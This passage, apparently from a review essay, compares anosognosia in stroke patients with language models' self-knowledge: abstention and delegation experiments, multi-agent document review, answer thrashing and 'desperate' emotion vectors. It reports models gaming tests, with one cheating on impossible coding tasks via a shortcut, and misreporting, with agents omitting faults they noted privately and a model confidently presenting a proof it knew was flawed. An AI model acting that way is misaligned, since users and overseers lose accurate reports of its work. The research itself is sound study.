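A later experiment avoids part of this problem. In the study linking stated confidence to readiness to commit, Kumaran extracted a direction specific to stated confidence from Gemma 4's activity right after it answered, before any mention of abstaining. Steering the model along this direction still changed how often it later abstained. This is better evidence that the report and the choice draw on the same internal state. If they do, the choice is less likely to reveal something missing from the report.

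Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100 percent. GPT-4o was more cautious than instructed. With the threshold at 46 percent, it abstained about half the time when its calibrated confidence was 80 percent. With the same prompt, Gemma hardly abstained until the threshold reached 80 percent, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at the top threshold. The wording of the prompt can therefore affect how readily a model declines, just as it can affect the model's stated confidence.

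### Delegating to a teammate

In the abstention task, abstaining is a fifth option listed with the answers. If no answer has a high probability, the model may choose to abstain for that reason alone, without assessing its own chances of being right. Ackerman (2025) considered this problem in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, using a task called the Delegate Game, and found that models could still succeed in a version where they produced only the decision to answer or delegate.

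The prompt first shows the model a record of how a fictional teammate did on 50 earlier questions. The model then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, with the goal of getting as many right as possible for the team. Ackerman had already tested every model on the same questions, and so knew which questions each model tended to get wrong. The game used science and factual questions, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

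A model could do well by delegating questions that look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled for each question's subject, its length and its share of non-alphabetic characters, along with human difficulty ratings for the science questions. For some models, the controls also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The remaining relationship is a partial correlation. With one control variable z, it is

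r(xy·z) = (r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)].

Suppose a model's choice to answer correlates at 0.40 with being right, and both correlate at 0.50 with how easy the question looks. The partial correlation, controlling for how easy the question looks, is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20, so half of the apparent self-knowledge came from the question's apparent ease.

Many of the 17 models had significant partial correlations, and newer models generally did better, but the highest was only 0.3. Few models succeeded on all four sets of questions. The choices followed the models' own uncertainty somewhat more closely, with a highest partial correlation of nearly 0.5. Ackerman measured this uncertainty by how widely a model had spread its probability over the options in the original test. Much of the weakness may therefore come from the uncertainty signal itself, which separates right from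 wrong answers only moderately well.

A question's surface features often influenced delegation as much as the model's own uncertainty did, sometimes in the wrong direction. Nearly 30 percent of the surface features that significantly predicted delegation marked questions that the model was better at. For instance, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them.

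The model's self-knowledge benefits a team only if the team does better than its stronger member would alone. If the model would get 50 percent right and the teammate 60, the model could get the team to 60 percent by always delegating. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat this standard on any set of questions, by 5.4 points on multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on short-answer factual ones. In nearly every case, OpenAI's models delegated too little, and some did so even when the teammate had a perfect record.

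*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, had found what looked like a large difference between question formats. Eight of 11 models improved their accuracy by delegating on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on short-answer factual questions. When the factual questions came with answer options, several of the models that had failed to improve did so. It seemed that the models had to see the right answer to tell whether they knew it.

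Other differences explain most of this gap. Some models delegated far too much or too little, and some changed answers that were originally correct. Changing a correct answer lowers accuracy more when the question has no options, because a guess among four options is right at least a quarter of the time, while a guess at an obscure name is almost never right. When the analysis instead correlated each choice with the model's original result, most models showed some self-knowledge in both formats, and the highest correlation was 0.32. In Ackerman's later analysis, the difference between formats was not significant (p = 0.08).

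The models' explanations of their choices were less reliable than the choices. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes invented a score for its own earlier answers, giving 22 percent when it delegated and 64 percent when it answered. Grok 3 noted that its teammate had got only 5 of 50 questions right but delegated anyway. It added what it would have answered, and this often matched its original answer.

Ackerman's second game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The prompt tells the model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing that answer, and asks for a different one. A model that can tell what it said before should always switch. Many models switched more often than after a neutral request to answer again, but at best about half as much as they should have. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini were the only models whose results on both sets of questions Ackerman could not explain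 by simpler strategies, such as picking at random. These were not the models that did best at delegating, so a model that can use one kind of information about itself may not be able to use another.

### Taking on paid work

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) penalized failure, unlike the shoelace task Ramachandran gave his patients. The researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, choosing the tasks so that the model could do half of them. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one lost $1, and declining cost nothing. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it learned the result before the next offer.

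If a model's probability of success is p, its expected profit from a contract is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars, so to maximize expected profit it should accept whenever p is above 0.5. All the models overestimated their chances, and their average estimates stayed above 50 percent even after repeated failures. Their decisions were mostly consistent with these estimates. For each model, Barkan and colleagues could find cut-offs that depended on its profit so far, and the model generally accepted contracts when its estimate was above the cut-off and declined them when it was below.

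But many of the larger models became more cautious than their estimates suggested. After several contracts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of those it was offered, the ideal rate, although its average estimate had fallen much less. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its choices, and made almost no profit.

Sonnet's behaviour resembles that of a patient who says that both hands work and then picks the one-handed task. Barkan and colleagues explain it as risk aversion. If a model accepts only when its stated chance of success is above 80 percent, it behaves as if losing a dollar mattered four times as much as gaining one, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. But a model that weighed gains and losses equally and treated a stated 80 percent as 50 percent would make the same choices. The risk-aversion calculation assumes that the model acts on its stated figure, so it can't rule out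 a lower, unstated estimate.

The contracts a model declines help show whether it is only being cautious or is using information missing from its estimates. Because half of the tasks are feasible, the average profit per contract is ½(A − B), where A and B are the shares of feasible and infeasible contracts that the model accepts. A model that accepts everything earns nothing, however well its estimates rank the tasks, so raising the cut-off on those estimates can make it profitable. Barkan and colleagues attribute most of the Claude Sonnet models' gains to a higher cut-off, because the models' estimates became only slightly better at ranking the tasks. If the models had used information missing from their estimates, their decisions should have departed from the cut-off in ways that increased their profit.

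The design made such departures unlikely. The model wrote its estimate immediately before its decision in the same reply, so it may simply have followed that number. The researchers also instructed it to decline contracts when it wasn't confident and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, so some of its caution could have come from following instructions. They used only tasks that either all or none of the original models could do, so even good choices might have reflected the tasks' general difficulty rather than knowledge of the model's own abilities.

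Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models to re-estimate their chances of success after every step of long programming tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, unlike some stroke patients, who admit their paralysis when they try to move. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

### Choices against reports

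Kumaran's study of commitment separates the report from the choice more carefully, because the models rated their confidence before any prompt mentioned abstaining. All four non-reasoning models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones on each of two sets of questions, by 2.8 to 22.4 percentage points. By the formula above, these choices have AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61.

The models' stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65 when they gave it as a category and 0.51 to 0.68 when they gave it as a number. If the reports were split at a single cut-off, an AUROC of 0.65 would drop to about 0.61, the same as for the best choices. These ranges don't show how each model's choices compare with its own reports, but they provide no evidence that the choices were better informed. Token probabilities did better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80.

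The result closest to implicit awareness comes from the Delegate Game. For models with available token probabilities, Ackerman also asked for confidence ratings on the same questions and compared these with the models' choices in the game. In most cases the choices followed the models' original uncertainty more closely than the ratings did, and the ratings depended more on how hard the question looked. By this measure, the models acted on information that their confidence ratings partly left out.

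However, the advantage concerns the models' uncertainty, not whether they were right. The game also gave the models more information than the request for a rating did, including 50 example questions and a teammate's results. A fairer comparison would show the models the same examples before asking for either a choice or a rating. None of these studies shows a model whose choices clearly separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than its reports do, although the incomplete figures for Gemma 3 27B leave that possibility open. The newest models in the Delegate Game date from August 2025, so current models might do better.

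Varying the threshold would give a model's choices a graded scale, which stated confidence already has. If a model faces the same question at eleven thresholds, as in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, the number of times it declines is a score from 0 to 11. Researchers could compare the AUROC of that score with the AUROC of confidence stated in a separate conversation. They could also check whether the two together predict errors better than stated confidence alone, because the score might predict some errors that stated confidence misses, even if the score is no better overall.

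## Records of models passing over faults they had registered

Experiments on choices cover thousands of decisions but show little about how a model reached any one of them. Records of longer tasks include what a model wrote at each step and sometimes its internal activity. Like case reports of stroke patients, these records are detailed but provide weak evidence of how often something happens or why.

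### Reviewing a document in parts

The fullest records come from a psychiatrist's study of document review. In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) gave ten models four long documents, including a fund prospectus and a software licence agreement. Each document contained four contradictions between distant sections. In the licence agreement, for example, one clause sent all disputes to arbitration in Singapore, while another sent disputes about termination to a court in Tokyo.

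In one condition, a single copy of the model reviewed the whole document. In the other, the software assigned different sections to five copies of the model, called agents, and combined their work into one report. Another model, which had the answer key, checked whether the report named each contradiction. Fukui also used versions of the document without the contradictions to measure false alarms.

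| Model | Found by one agent | Found by five agents | False alarms with five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.4% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.2% | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.5% | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning | 76.9% | 26.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Grok-4 | 78.8% | 0% | 0% |
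| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4% | 1.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 0% | 0% |

Nine of the models found most of the contradictions when one agent had the whole document, but missed most or all of them when five agents shared the work. Most of these misses are not evidence of hidden knowledge, because an agent that reviews only one of two clauses cannot tell that they conflict.

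The experiment was also flawed because the software assigned sections to the agents using names from a generic technical specification, which did not match the four documents. Fukui corrected the assignments and repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, without extended reasoning, on two of the documents. Detection still fell from 87.5 percent with one agent to 15.0 percent with five, so the wrong names don't explain the drop, at least for this model.

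Later Claude models missed fewer contradictions but raised more false alarms. Fukui attributes both changes to a looser criterion for reporting a fault, and links this to Anthropic's strengthening of its alignment training. But the two Opus 4.7 rows are the same model with extended reasoning off and on, and turning it on nearly doubled detection, so at least part of the trend comes from something other than training.

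### What the agents wrote privately

Twice during each run, the software prompted every agent for private notes, which it kept separate from the review. Fukui compares these notes with the final reports in runs where the report mentioned none of the four contradictions.

In one such run, a team of Claude Opus 4.7 agents with extended reasoning reviewed the licence agreement. One agent noted privately that the contract read as "mutual on the surface and ran one direction underneath", which became visible only when several distant sections were compared. Another wrote that every asymmetry favoured the same party. The final report called the contract "a beautiful artifact, in a grim way", and ended by approving the team's own work and praising its collaboration. The agents also worried whether they had been fair to an absent colleague called Emma.

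Grok-4 found two of the same four contradictions when it worked alone. With five agents it found none, and the closing discussion was about the group's internal politics. Fukui describes no private note in this run that identified a contradiction, so the agents may never have registered one.

The notes in the Opus run show that the agents had registered something wrong with the contract, but not that they had registered the four contradictions missing from the report. Fukui considers the notes to be, in substance, the finding that the contradictions were meant to elicit, which seems too generous. The agents noted that the contract was one-sided, but a one-sided contract can be consistent. None of the passages Fukui quotes mentions the conflict between arbitration in Singapore and the court in Tokyo.

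The agents seem to have had enough information to find them. The note about distant sections cites sections 2, 3, 5, 8 and 11, far more than one agent's share. So the explanation that nobody could see both clauses is less convincing for this run.

It is also unclear how much of what the agents wrote privately could have reached the final report. If the step that combined their reviews did not have access to the notes, the insight may have been lost there, just as a doctor may write a discharge letter without knowing that a nurse noted the patient's weak arm in a personal notebook. The remark about a beautiful artifact suggests that some of the insight did get through.

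### Indifference or unawareness

Fukui argues that anosodiaphoria, Babinski's term for indifference to an acknowledged paralysis, is a better comparison than anosognosia, because the agents acknowledge the fault in their notes. On this view, the agents recognised that something was wrong but did not treat it as something they had to report. Fukui uses the term only to describe the behaviour, and does not suggest that a model has feelings to lose or a mechanism like that of a damaged brain.

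Fukui also distinguishes the pattern from sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear. Leaving out the contradictions did not please anyone in particular, and the agents' concern was for the quality of their work and for Emma. Fukui's data are not enough to determine why they focused on these.

The comparison with anosodiaphoria is also imperfect, because a patient with that condition says "yes, my arm is paralysed" when the doctor asks, while the final report, which is what a client would read, did not acknowledge the contradictions. The case fits only if the private notes are treated as the patient's answer and the report as the patient's lack of concern.

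The notes don't show implicit awareness either. The agents wrote them when asked, so they belong with explicit awareness, and nobody measured the agents' internal activity. The closest clinical parallel may be the patients who rated their own abilities as high but lowered the rating when they imagined the examiner in their place. In both cases, the answers depend on how and where the question is asked. The request for private notes might even have prompted the agents to reflect on the contract in a way they otherwise wouldn't have.

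More fundamentally, the fault was in the contract rather than in the model. A radiologist who sees a fracture on an X-ray and leaves it out of the report has made a serious mistake, but has no deficit to be unaware of. The agents' own deficit was that each was responsible for only part of the document. In 38 of 120 runs that Fukui examined, agents pointed out a related problem, that their assigned sections did not match the document. The agents missed all four contradictions about as often in those runs as in the others (p = 0.42), so noticing the problem did not detectably help them compensate for it.

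### Why the pattern has no reliable rate

Fukui tried to count how often a report gave false reassurance about something it had missed. A language model judged the reports using three versions of the instructions, and Fukui compared its judgments with hand-coded examples. Precision, the share of flagged reports that did give false reassurance, ranged from about 17 to 50 percent.

Searching for reassuring words did not work either. "Resolved" appeared in sentences that raised a problem, and "locked" often meant only that the agents had agreed on something. One model wrote dozens of all-clear phrases in a single run, mostly about matters that were fine.

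Fukui explains that whether "this is ready" is false reassurance depends on what the report missed and what a competent reviewer would have flagged, as well as on the report itself. Fukui also declined to use agreement between human raters as the standard, because the raters might share a blind spot. But the precision figures depend on hand-coded examples, so the study still relied partly on human judgement.

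It would be easier to score how often agents registered a fault that the report left out than to score indifference. The model that checked the reports against the answer key could also check the private notes, and researchers could count the contradictions that appear in the notes but not in the report. Fukui has released the notes, the reports and the answer keys, so others could do this.

### Working out one answer and writing another

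In "answer thrashing", the fault is in the model's own output. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives an example from training in which the model had to find a triangle's area. It correctly calculated 24, but wrote 48. It remarked that it kept writing 48 by accident, suggested that a demon had possessed it, calculated 24 again, and gave 48 as its final answer.

The training data contained the wrong answer to this problem, so the model had received a higher reward for answering 48. Anthropic traced the answer to an internal feature that promoted writing "48" and was active while the model processed the problem, before it had calculated anything. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's internal activity in words. Its description of the activity at one token in the problem included "the standard answer is 48".

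The model had apparently memorised one answer and calculated another, and it kept giving the memorised one. This resembles errors in which a model completes a sentence with a familiar association, except that here the correct answer also appeared in the text.

Answer thrashing is almost the opposite of denial, because the model repeatedly stated its error. It is closer to what happens when patients admit that they are paralysed and then reach for their knitting. But the last line of the solution gave 48 with no sign of doubt, so someone who saw only that line would not have known about the conflict.

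Anthropic later found that thrashing can have causes other than a wrong answer in the training data. In a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, it also affected things like variable names in code, which suggests that memorised sequences in general can cause it. The model usually recovered, but sometimes returned an empty answer. Thrashing occurred in roughly one in 10,000 training transcripts, about 70 percent less often than with Opus 4.6.

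### How researchers label activity as "desperate"

Some of these records include measurements of the model's internal activity that researchers have labelled with the names of emotions. These measurements are the closest counterpart to the emotional and bodily responses of patients who deny a paralysis, but the labels need explaining.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters who felt a particular emotion, and collected 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotion words. They recorded the model's activity as it processed the stories. To get a direction called the "desperate" vector, they subtracted the average activity across all the emotions from the average for the "desperate" stories, then removed patterns that were also common in emotionally neutral text.

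The label therefore comes from stories about fictional characters, not from anything the model reported about itself. The vectors respond to meaning as well as to particular words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to a dangerous level, though nothing else in the message changed. But the vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, which may be the user's or a character's. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state of the model in them and stress that the results do not imply that the model feels anything.

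### Repeated failure

Sofroniew and colleagues also gave the model programming tasks with no honest solution. In one, it had to write a function that added up a list of numbers faster than was realistically possible. Activity along the "desperate" vector was low at first and rose as the tests failed. It rose further when the model considered a shortcut that worked only for evenly spaced numbers, and fell once the shortcut passed the tests.

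The researchers tested whether this activity affected the model's behaviour by steering the model along the vector in seven such tasks. The model cheated about 5 percent of the time when they subtracted the vector and about 70 percent when they added it. Steering with the "calm" vector had the opposite effect.

When the researchers reduced activity related to "calm", the model wrote in capitals and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. When they added activity related to "desperate", the text sometimes showed no emotion at all. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, describes the reasoning then as composed and methodical. Activity related to an emotion can therefore change what a model does without showing in what it writes. However, the researchers had added that activity, so the result does not show how often this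 happens without steering.

It also doesn't show that the model had registered a failure it left unreported, because the test results were in the text and the model wrote about them openly. Answer thrashing doesn't show this either. Averaged over 40 examples in Mythos Preview, vectors such as "stubborn" and "outraged" became more active at the first wrong answer, stayed high while the model kept repeating it, and returned to normal when it recovered. But the model wrote complaints about the error throughout, so the vectors may have reflected the complaints as much as the error.

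In Opus 4.6, a feature related to panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but also during many long stretches of reasoning in which the model expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that the feature was active in about 0.5 percent of training episodes, while thrashing was much rarer.

Figures on how often models express distress come from the text alone, so they can't include failures that a model didn't mention. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that, during training, answers with high uncertainty and repeated reversals were three to five times as likely to express distress. Of ordinary chat conversations, 1.5 percent showed negative emotion, and about nine in ten of those involved a failed task.

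One record from Mythos Preview is a closer example of a model leaving a fault it had noticed out of its final report. The model had to prove an inequality that could not be proved. It soon noticed that the problem was underspecified, but it kept trying, and "desperate" activity rose. It then settled for a trivial case with some variables set to zero, reworked this approach 56 times, and confidently presented an incorrect proof.

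At this point the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors became more active, in line with the confident text. If the emotion vectors worked like the sweating of a patient shown a familiar face they don't recognise, we might expect the vectors to still show some sign of the problem. This is a single transcript, though, and another measurement might have found a trace of the fault. A more systematic test would compare the vectors on right and wrong answers that a model states with equal confidence and without comment. If the "desperate" or "nervous" vector were more active on the wrong answers, even among questions of similar difficulty, it would be responding to errors that the text does not mention.

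## When hidden information counts as knowledge

Even if the "nervous" vector turned out to be more active when a model confidently stated wrong answers, it would still be unclear whether the model knew they were wrong. The problem is simpler to see in stroke patients. A neurologist may be able to tell from a brain scan alone that a patient's left arm is paralysed, because the scan shows damage to the pathways that move it. The patient's brain therefore contains information about the paralysis, but that alone does not mean the patient knows about it.

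### From information to knowledge

Inferring knowledge from the presence of information takes several steps. For a language model, the deficit is usually an error in its answer.

1. Some state of the patient's brain, or of the model's activity, carries information about the deficit, so an observer could decode it.
2. The patient or the model uses this information.
3. The information is about the deficit itself, and not about something that merely tends to accompany it.
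4. The information is available for more than one purpose.
5. Anyone or anything with such information knows about the deficit.

Carrying information is not enough for knowledge, because it requires only a statistical link. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes, but the tree does not know its age.

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that is in a usable format from information that a system actually uses. The signals leaving the eye contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them further to make that information usable. A linear probe partly tests format, because later layers could probably extract whatever such a simple formula can. But Baker and colleagues point out that information can be relevant and easy to extract and still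 play no part in behaviour. This seems to be true of Gemma 3, because probes decoded its confidence from a control token where steering had no effect.

A system may also use a state that is about something other than the deficit. According to Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Harding proposed in 2023 that a state represents something only if it could also misrepresent it. A heart that races after a run doesn't misrepresent its owner as excited, because heart rate isn't about excitement. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects Harding's requirement as part of a general definition, but it suggests a useful test. A state that registers errors should sometimes signal an error that didn't happen, and the system should then act as if it had made one.

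To count as knowledge, information must be usable for more than one purpose, which rules out reflexes. Pupils narrow in bright light, but that reflex alone doesn't help anyone decide whether to buy sunglasses. Someone who knows that their arm is paralysed can use that knowledge to choose a task, place a hand on a tray, ask for help or answer a doctor.

Most philosophers hold that knowing something requires believing it. Since the deficit is real, a belief that it exists would be true, so the dispute is mainly about whether the patient or model has that belief. Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, distinguishes accounts that attribute implicit states to a person from accounts that attribute them to some part of the person's mind. The distinction matters because a patient's motor system could register that the arm hasn't moved without the patient believing it.

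### States that inform beliefs without being beliefs

*Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) uses "subdoxastic" for states that help cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. In one example, men looked at two almost identical photographs of the same person, one retouched to enlarge the pupils. They found the retouched face more attractive but generally couldn't say what was different. Their visual systems had evidently registered the size of the pupils, but it seems wrong to say that the men believed the pupils were larger.

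Stich gives two reasons for this. People can normally report what they believe when asked, and they can combine a belief with almost any other belief to draw a conclusion. Suppose a speaker's brain stores a certain rule of grammar, and the speaker comes to believe that Chomsky is mistaken if that rule exists. The speaker won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, whereas a linguist who believed in the rule would.

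Researchers could give a similar test to patients who grip trays near the middle. They could tell a patient that the ward helps anyone with a paralysed arm to cut up their food, then see whether the patient asks for help at lunch. If the patient's information about the paralysis affects only where they grip the tray, it is subdoxastic by Stich's standard.

Stich allows one exception. A state that someone can't report might still be a belief if some mechanism is actively blocking access to it. Whether patients with anosognosia believe they are paralyzed therefore depends partly on why they don't report it. The information could be a belief if they repress it, but it is more likely to be subdoxastic if the stroke has prevented it from ever being integrated with their beliefs.

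An admission doesn't show whether the person already held the belief or formed it when asked. When someone asks for your mother's maiden name, the question brings to mind a belief you already had. When someone asks about the pupils in the photographs, Stich thinks the question more likely leads you to form a new belief. Mrs. M.'s admission after the cold water is ambiguous in the same way.

Declan Smithies, in a blog post also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, drops Stich's second requirement and keeps the first. He holds that to believe something is to be disposed to judge it true when you consider the question. On this view, a patient who always judges that the arm is fine does not believe it is paralysed, however much their behaviour adapts to the paralysis. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* takes the opposite side, arguing that philosophers have overestimated the sophistication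 of what people say and underestimated that of what they do, and that both are equally good candidates for belief. Patients' speech supports part of this argument, since some patients admit the paralysis and then plan as if they had never said it.

### Levy's case for contradictory beliefs

Neil Levy argued in 2009 that some patients with anosognosia believe both that their arm works and that it doesn't. Porcher explains that Levy was answering Alfred Mele, who thinks people can deceive themselves simply by treating evidence in a biased way and had asked for convincing evidence that anyone ever holds two contradictory beliefs. Levy's account has three conditions. First, the patient believes that the limb is healthy. Second, the patient also believes, or strongly suspects, that it is seriously impaired, and finds this disturbing. Third, this disturbing belief or suspicion causes the patient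 to believe that the limb is healthy.

Levy based his case for the hidden belief on temporary remissions after cold water, the burning house, odd remarks such as Mrs. R.'s, and admissions after gentle prodding. He conceded that each piece of evidence was disputable but thought that together they made a strong case. Evidence adds up this way only if each piece is more likely with the hidden belief than without it. Four independent observations that were each twice as likely with the belief would multiply its odds by 16 (2⁴), while observations that were equally likely either way would leave the odds unchanged. Each of Levy's observations has a plausible explanation without a hidden belief, and the burning house involved neglect rather than denied paralysis.

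Porcher adds that Levy is too quick to treat a representation in the brain as a belief. Levy himself said some of the information was available only to the lowest degree, like the visual information people with blindsight use when they guess. The experiment with sentences about disability, published a year later, would have suited Levy's argument better, because it concerned the paralysis itself and suggested that the topic disturbed the patients.

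Porcher's most general objection is that contradictory beliefs explain nothing, because almost any behaviour would fit a patient who believes both that the arm works and that it doesn't. This is a good objection if the claim is only that the patient holds both beliefs. Levy could reply that one belief guides speech and the other guides the hand, which does allow predictions. But those predictions come from specifying what each state influences, and calling both states beliefs adds little.

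Other accounts need only one belief. *Anosognosia for Motor Impairments as a Delusion* treats the denial as an old belief that the patient keeps after the stroke. Hirstein, in *Self-Deception and Confabulation*, denies that the conflict in self-deception is between two beliefs. A patient may also believe they are paralyzed but not acknowledge it in an interview, since Langer and Bogousslavsky note that unawareness and denial can occur separately.

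Motives could still contribute to denial even if Levy's account is wrong. Sims (2017), in *Can Anosognosia for Hemiplegia be Explained as Motivated Self-Deception?*, argues that brain damage and a wish for an intact body both contribute. He draws on a theory in which the brain gives too much weight to its old expectations about the body, so new evidence fails to correct them. If a wish can strengthen such an expectation, it could motivate denial without the patient first believing that the arm is paralysed.

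### In-between cases

Eric Schwitzgebel thinks it is often a mistake to insist on a yes or no answer to whether someone believes something. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he describes Ben, who reads that the bridge on his way to work has closed and realises that he needs another route, but still drives towards the bridge the next two mornings. Philosophers have variously held that people like Ben believe what they say, believe what their actions suggest, switch between the two, or believe both.

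Schwitzgebel prefers to call these in-between cases, an idea he introduced in *In-Between Believing* (2001). He treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions, and a person may have only some of them. In the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will say so and warn others, but will also skate warily and shudder. Schwitzgebel compares an in-between case to a computer that is stable except just after a print job. When someone asks whether it is stable, the most accurate answer is to say when it crashes.

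*Mad Belief?* (2012) suggests that some delusions also fall between believing and not believing. This fits FG, who said every time that lifting the object would take two hands and then gripped it near the middle. FG was probably not switching between beliefs, because the statement and the grip were part of the same task. Switching is more plausible in patients with emergent awareness, whose admissions are brief.

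A weakness of the in-between view is that almost any mismatch between words and behaviour fits it. An adapted grip is one of the many dispositions that go with believing an arm is paralysed. A patient who also turned down the larger prize, asked for help and showed no surprise at failing would be much closer to having the belief. The view is therefore most informative when researchers measure several of these dispositions in the same patient.

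### Standards for beliefs in models

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for a language model's beliefs in its internal activity. They doubt that these beliefs can be found by offering the model bets, as economists can do with people, because a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. They give four standards for judging whether an internal state resembles a belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

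- Accuracy: the state should be right about claims that we would expect the model to get right.
- Coherence: it should stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and should fit with the model's other belief-like states.
- Uniformity: the same method should find it across different subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on it when producing its output.

Accuracy alone is not enough for hidden information to count as knowledge. In an earlier study, Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", to the kind of statements Azaria and Mitchell used for their probe. Accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even after the probes had trained on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. Coherence is not enough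 either, because a representation of "most Westerners believe this" can be as consistent across sentences as a representation of "this is true".

To test whether a model uses hidden information, researchers can shift its internal activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the activity it has for false statements, then ask it what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was probably relying on that internal state. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites experiments in which broadly similar interventions made models more truthful. But a model could represent whether a sentence about umbrellas is true without representing that its own last answer was false.

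For hidden knowledge of errors, the standards must apply to the claim "this answer is wrong". A coherent state would change very little if someone reworded the question, and lower confidence in one answer would go with higher confidence in the alternatives. The correctness probes do only moderately well on uniformity, because the one trained on trivia transferred to other factual subjects but not to maths.

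Behaviour may be more informative than Herrmann and Levinstein expected. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and found that, for highly capable models, it helped predict responses to new prompts. Researchers could look for hidden knowledge by inferring a model's belief about an answer from its choices and comparing that belief with the model's stated confidence. They would have to keep the prompts similar, because *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that models' beliefs depend on context far more than people's do.

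### Whether a model can introspect

A separate dispute is whether a model's statements about itself could ever report what is happening inside it. Supporters of what they call a lightweight account hold that a system introspects, whether or not it is conscious, if it represents its own mental states in a way that lets it use the information to guide its behaviour. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova gives three arguments against applying this account to current models.

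She first argues that introspection needs a subject who persists over time, and that a model's apparent personality is more like a character in a fictional diary. This may be true when a model's output describes past experiences, such as having had a long week. But it isn't obvious why estimating the chance that one answer is right would require a subject who persists beyond that answer.

Zakharova also argues that people who introspect can't be wrong about whose state they are reporting. If I notice that I am in doubt, I can't have mistaken someone else's doubt for my own. She argues that models base their reports on text, which could equally support a judgement about another system. In one experiment, a model estimated its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. It could have inferred the setting from how odd its earlier text looked, as any reader could.

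This is a strong objection to many self-reports, but it doesn't cover all of them. The compression adapter's correct reports must have depended on the model's activity, because every version received the same text.

Finally, Zakharova objects that the lightweight account covers far too much, because many systems regulate themselves but clearly don't introspect. Requiring that the information be available for more than one purpose would exclude the simplest of these, such as a thermostat, which uses its reading only to switch the heating on and off.

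### The conditions applied to six findings

The table applies the four conditions to three findings from patients and three from models. "Not shown" means the experiment did not test the condition or gave inconclusive results.

| Finding | An observer can decode the deficit | The patient or model uses the information | It is about the deficit | It serves more than one purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
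| Shifted grasp | Probably | Yes | Unclear | Not shown |
| Sentence interference | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Not shown |
| Bimanual coupling | No | No sign | No | No sign |
| Correctness probe | Yes | Not shown | Partly | Not shown |
| Compression trace | Yes | Only after training | No | No |
| Steered abstention | Weakly | Yes | Doubtful | Partly |

The shifted grasp probably meets the test for decoding, because five patients gripped the shorter objects clearly closer to the middle than someone lifting with two hands would. The information behind the grip must have guided the hand, so the patients used it. But it may have been information about how trays tip over, not about the paralysed arm. The same patients rarely admitted the paralysis when they attempted other tasks, so there is no sign that the information helped them there.

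In the sentence experiment, both groups were paralysed, but only the patients who denied it were slowed much by sentences about disability. An observer can therefore infer from the delay that the subject mattered to these patients, but only indirectly that they had a deficit. The hidden information affected their responses, which counts as use in Baker and colleagues' broad sense, but it didn't help them do anything. It could also have come from arguments with staff.

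Bimanual coupling ranks lowest as evidence of hidden knowledge, although it is some of the best evidence about what these patients intend. Their lines became oval, just as healthy people's do, so the drawings alone don't show that an arm was paralysed. Coupling doesn't rule out hidden knowledge either, because amputees, who know their arm is missing, show it too.

The correctness probe clearly decodes errors, but no probe can show that the model uses the information it decodes. The probe only partly meets the criterion that the information be about the deficit. It transferred to new factual subjects, but it may mostly detect unfamiliar names.

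Compression leaves a trace that an observer can decode almost perfectly, but the models needed an adapter to report the compression reliably. The adapter used the trace only for that report. The trace doesn't indicate an impairment, because it also appeared in compressed versions that had lost almost no ability.

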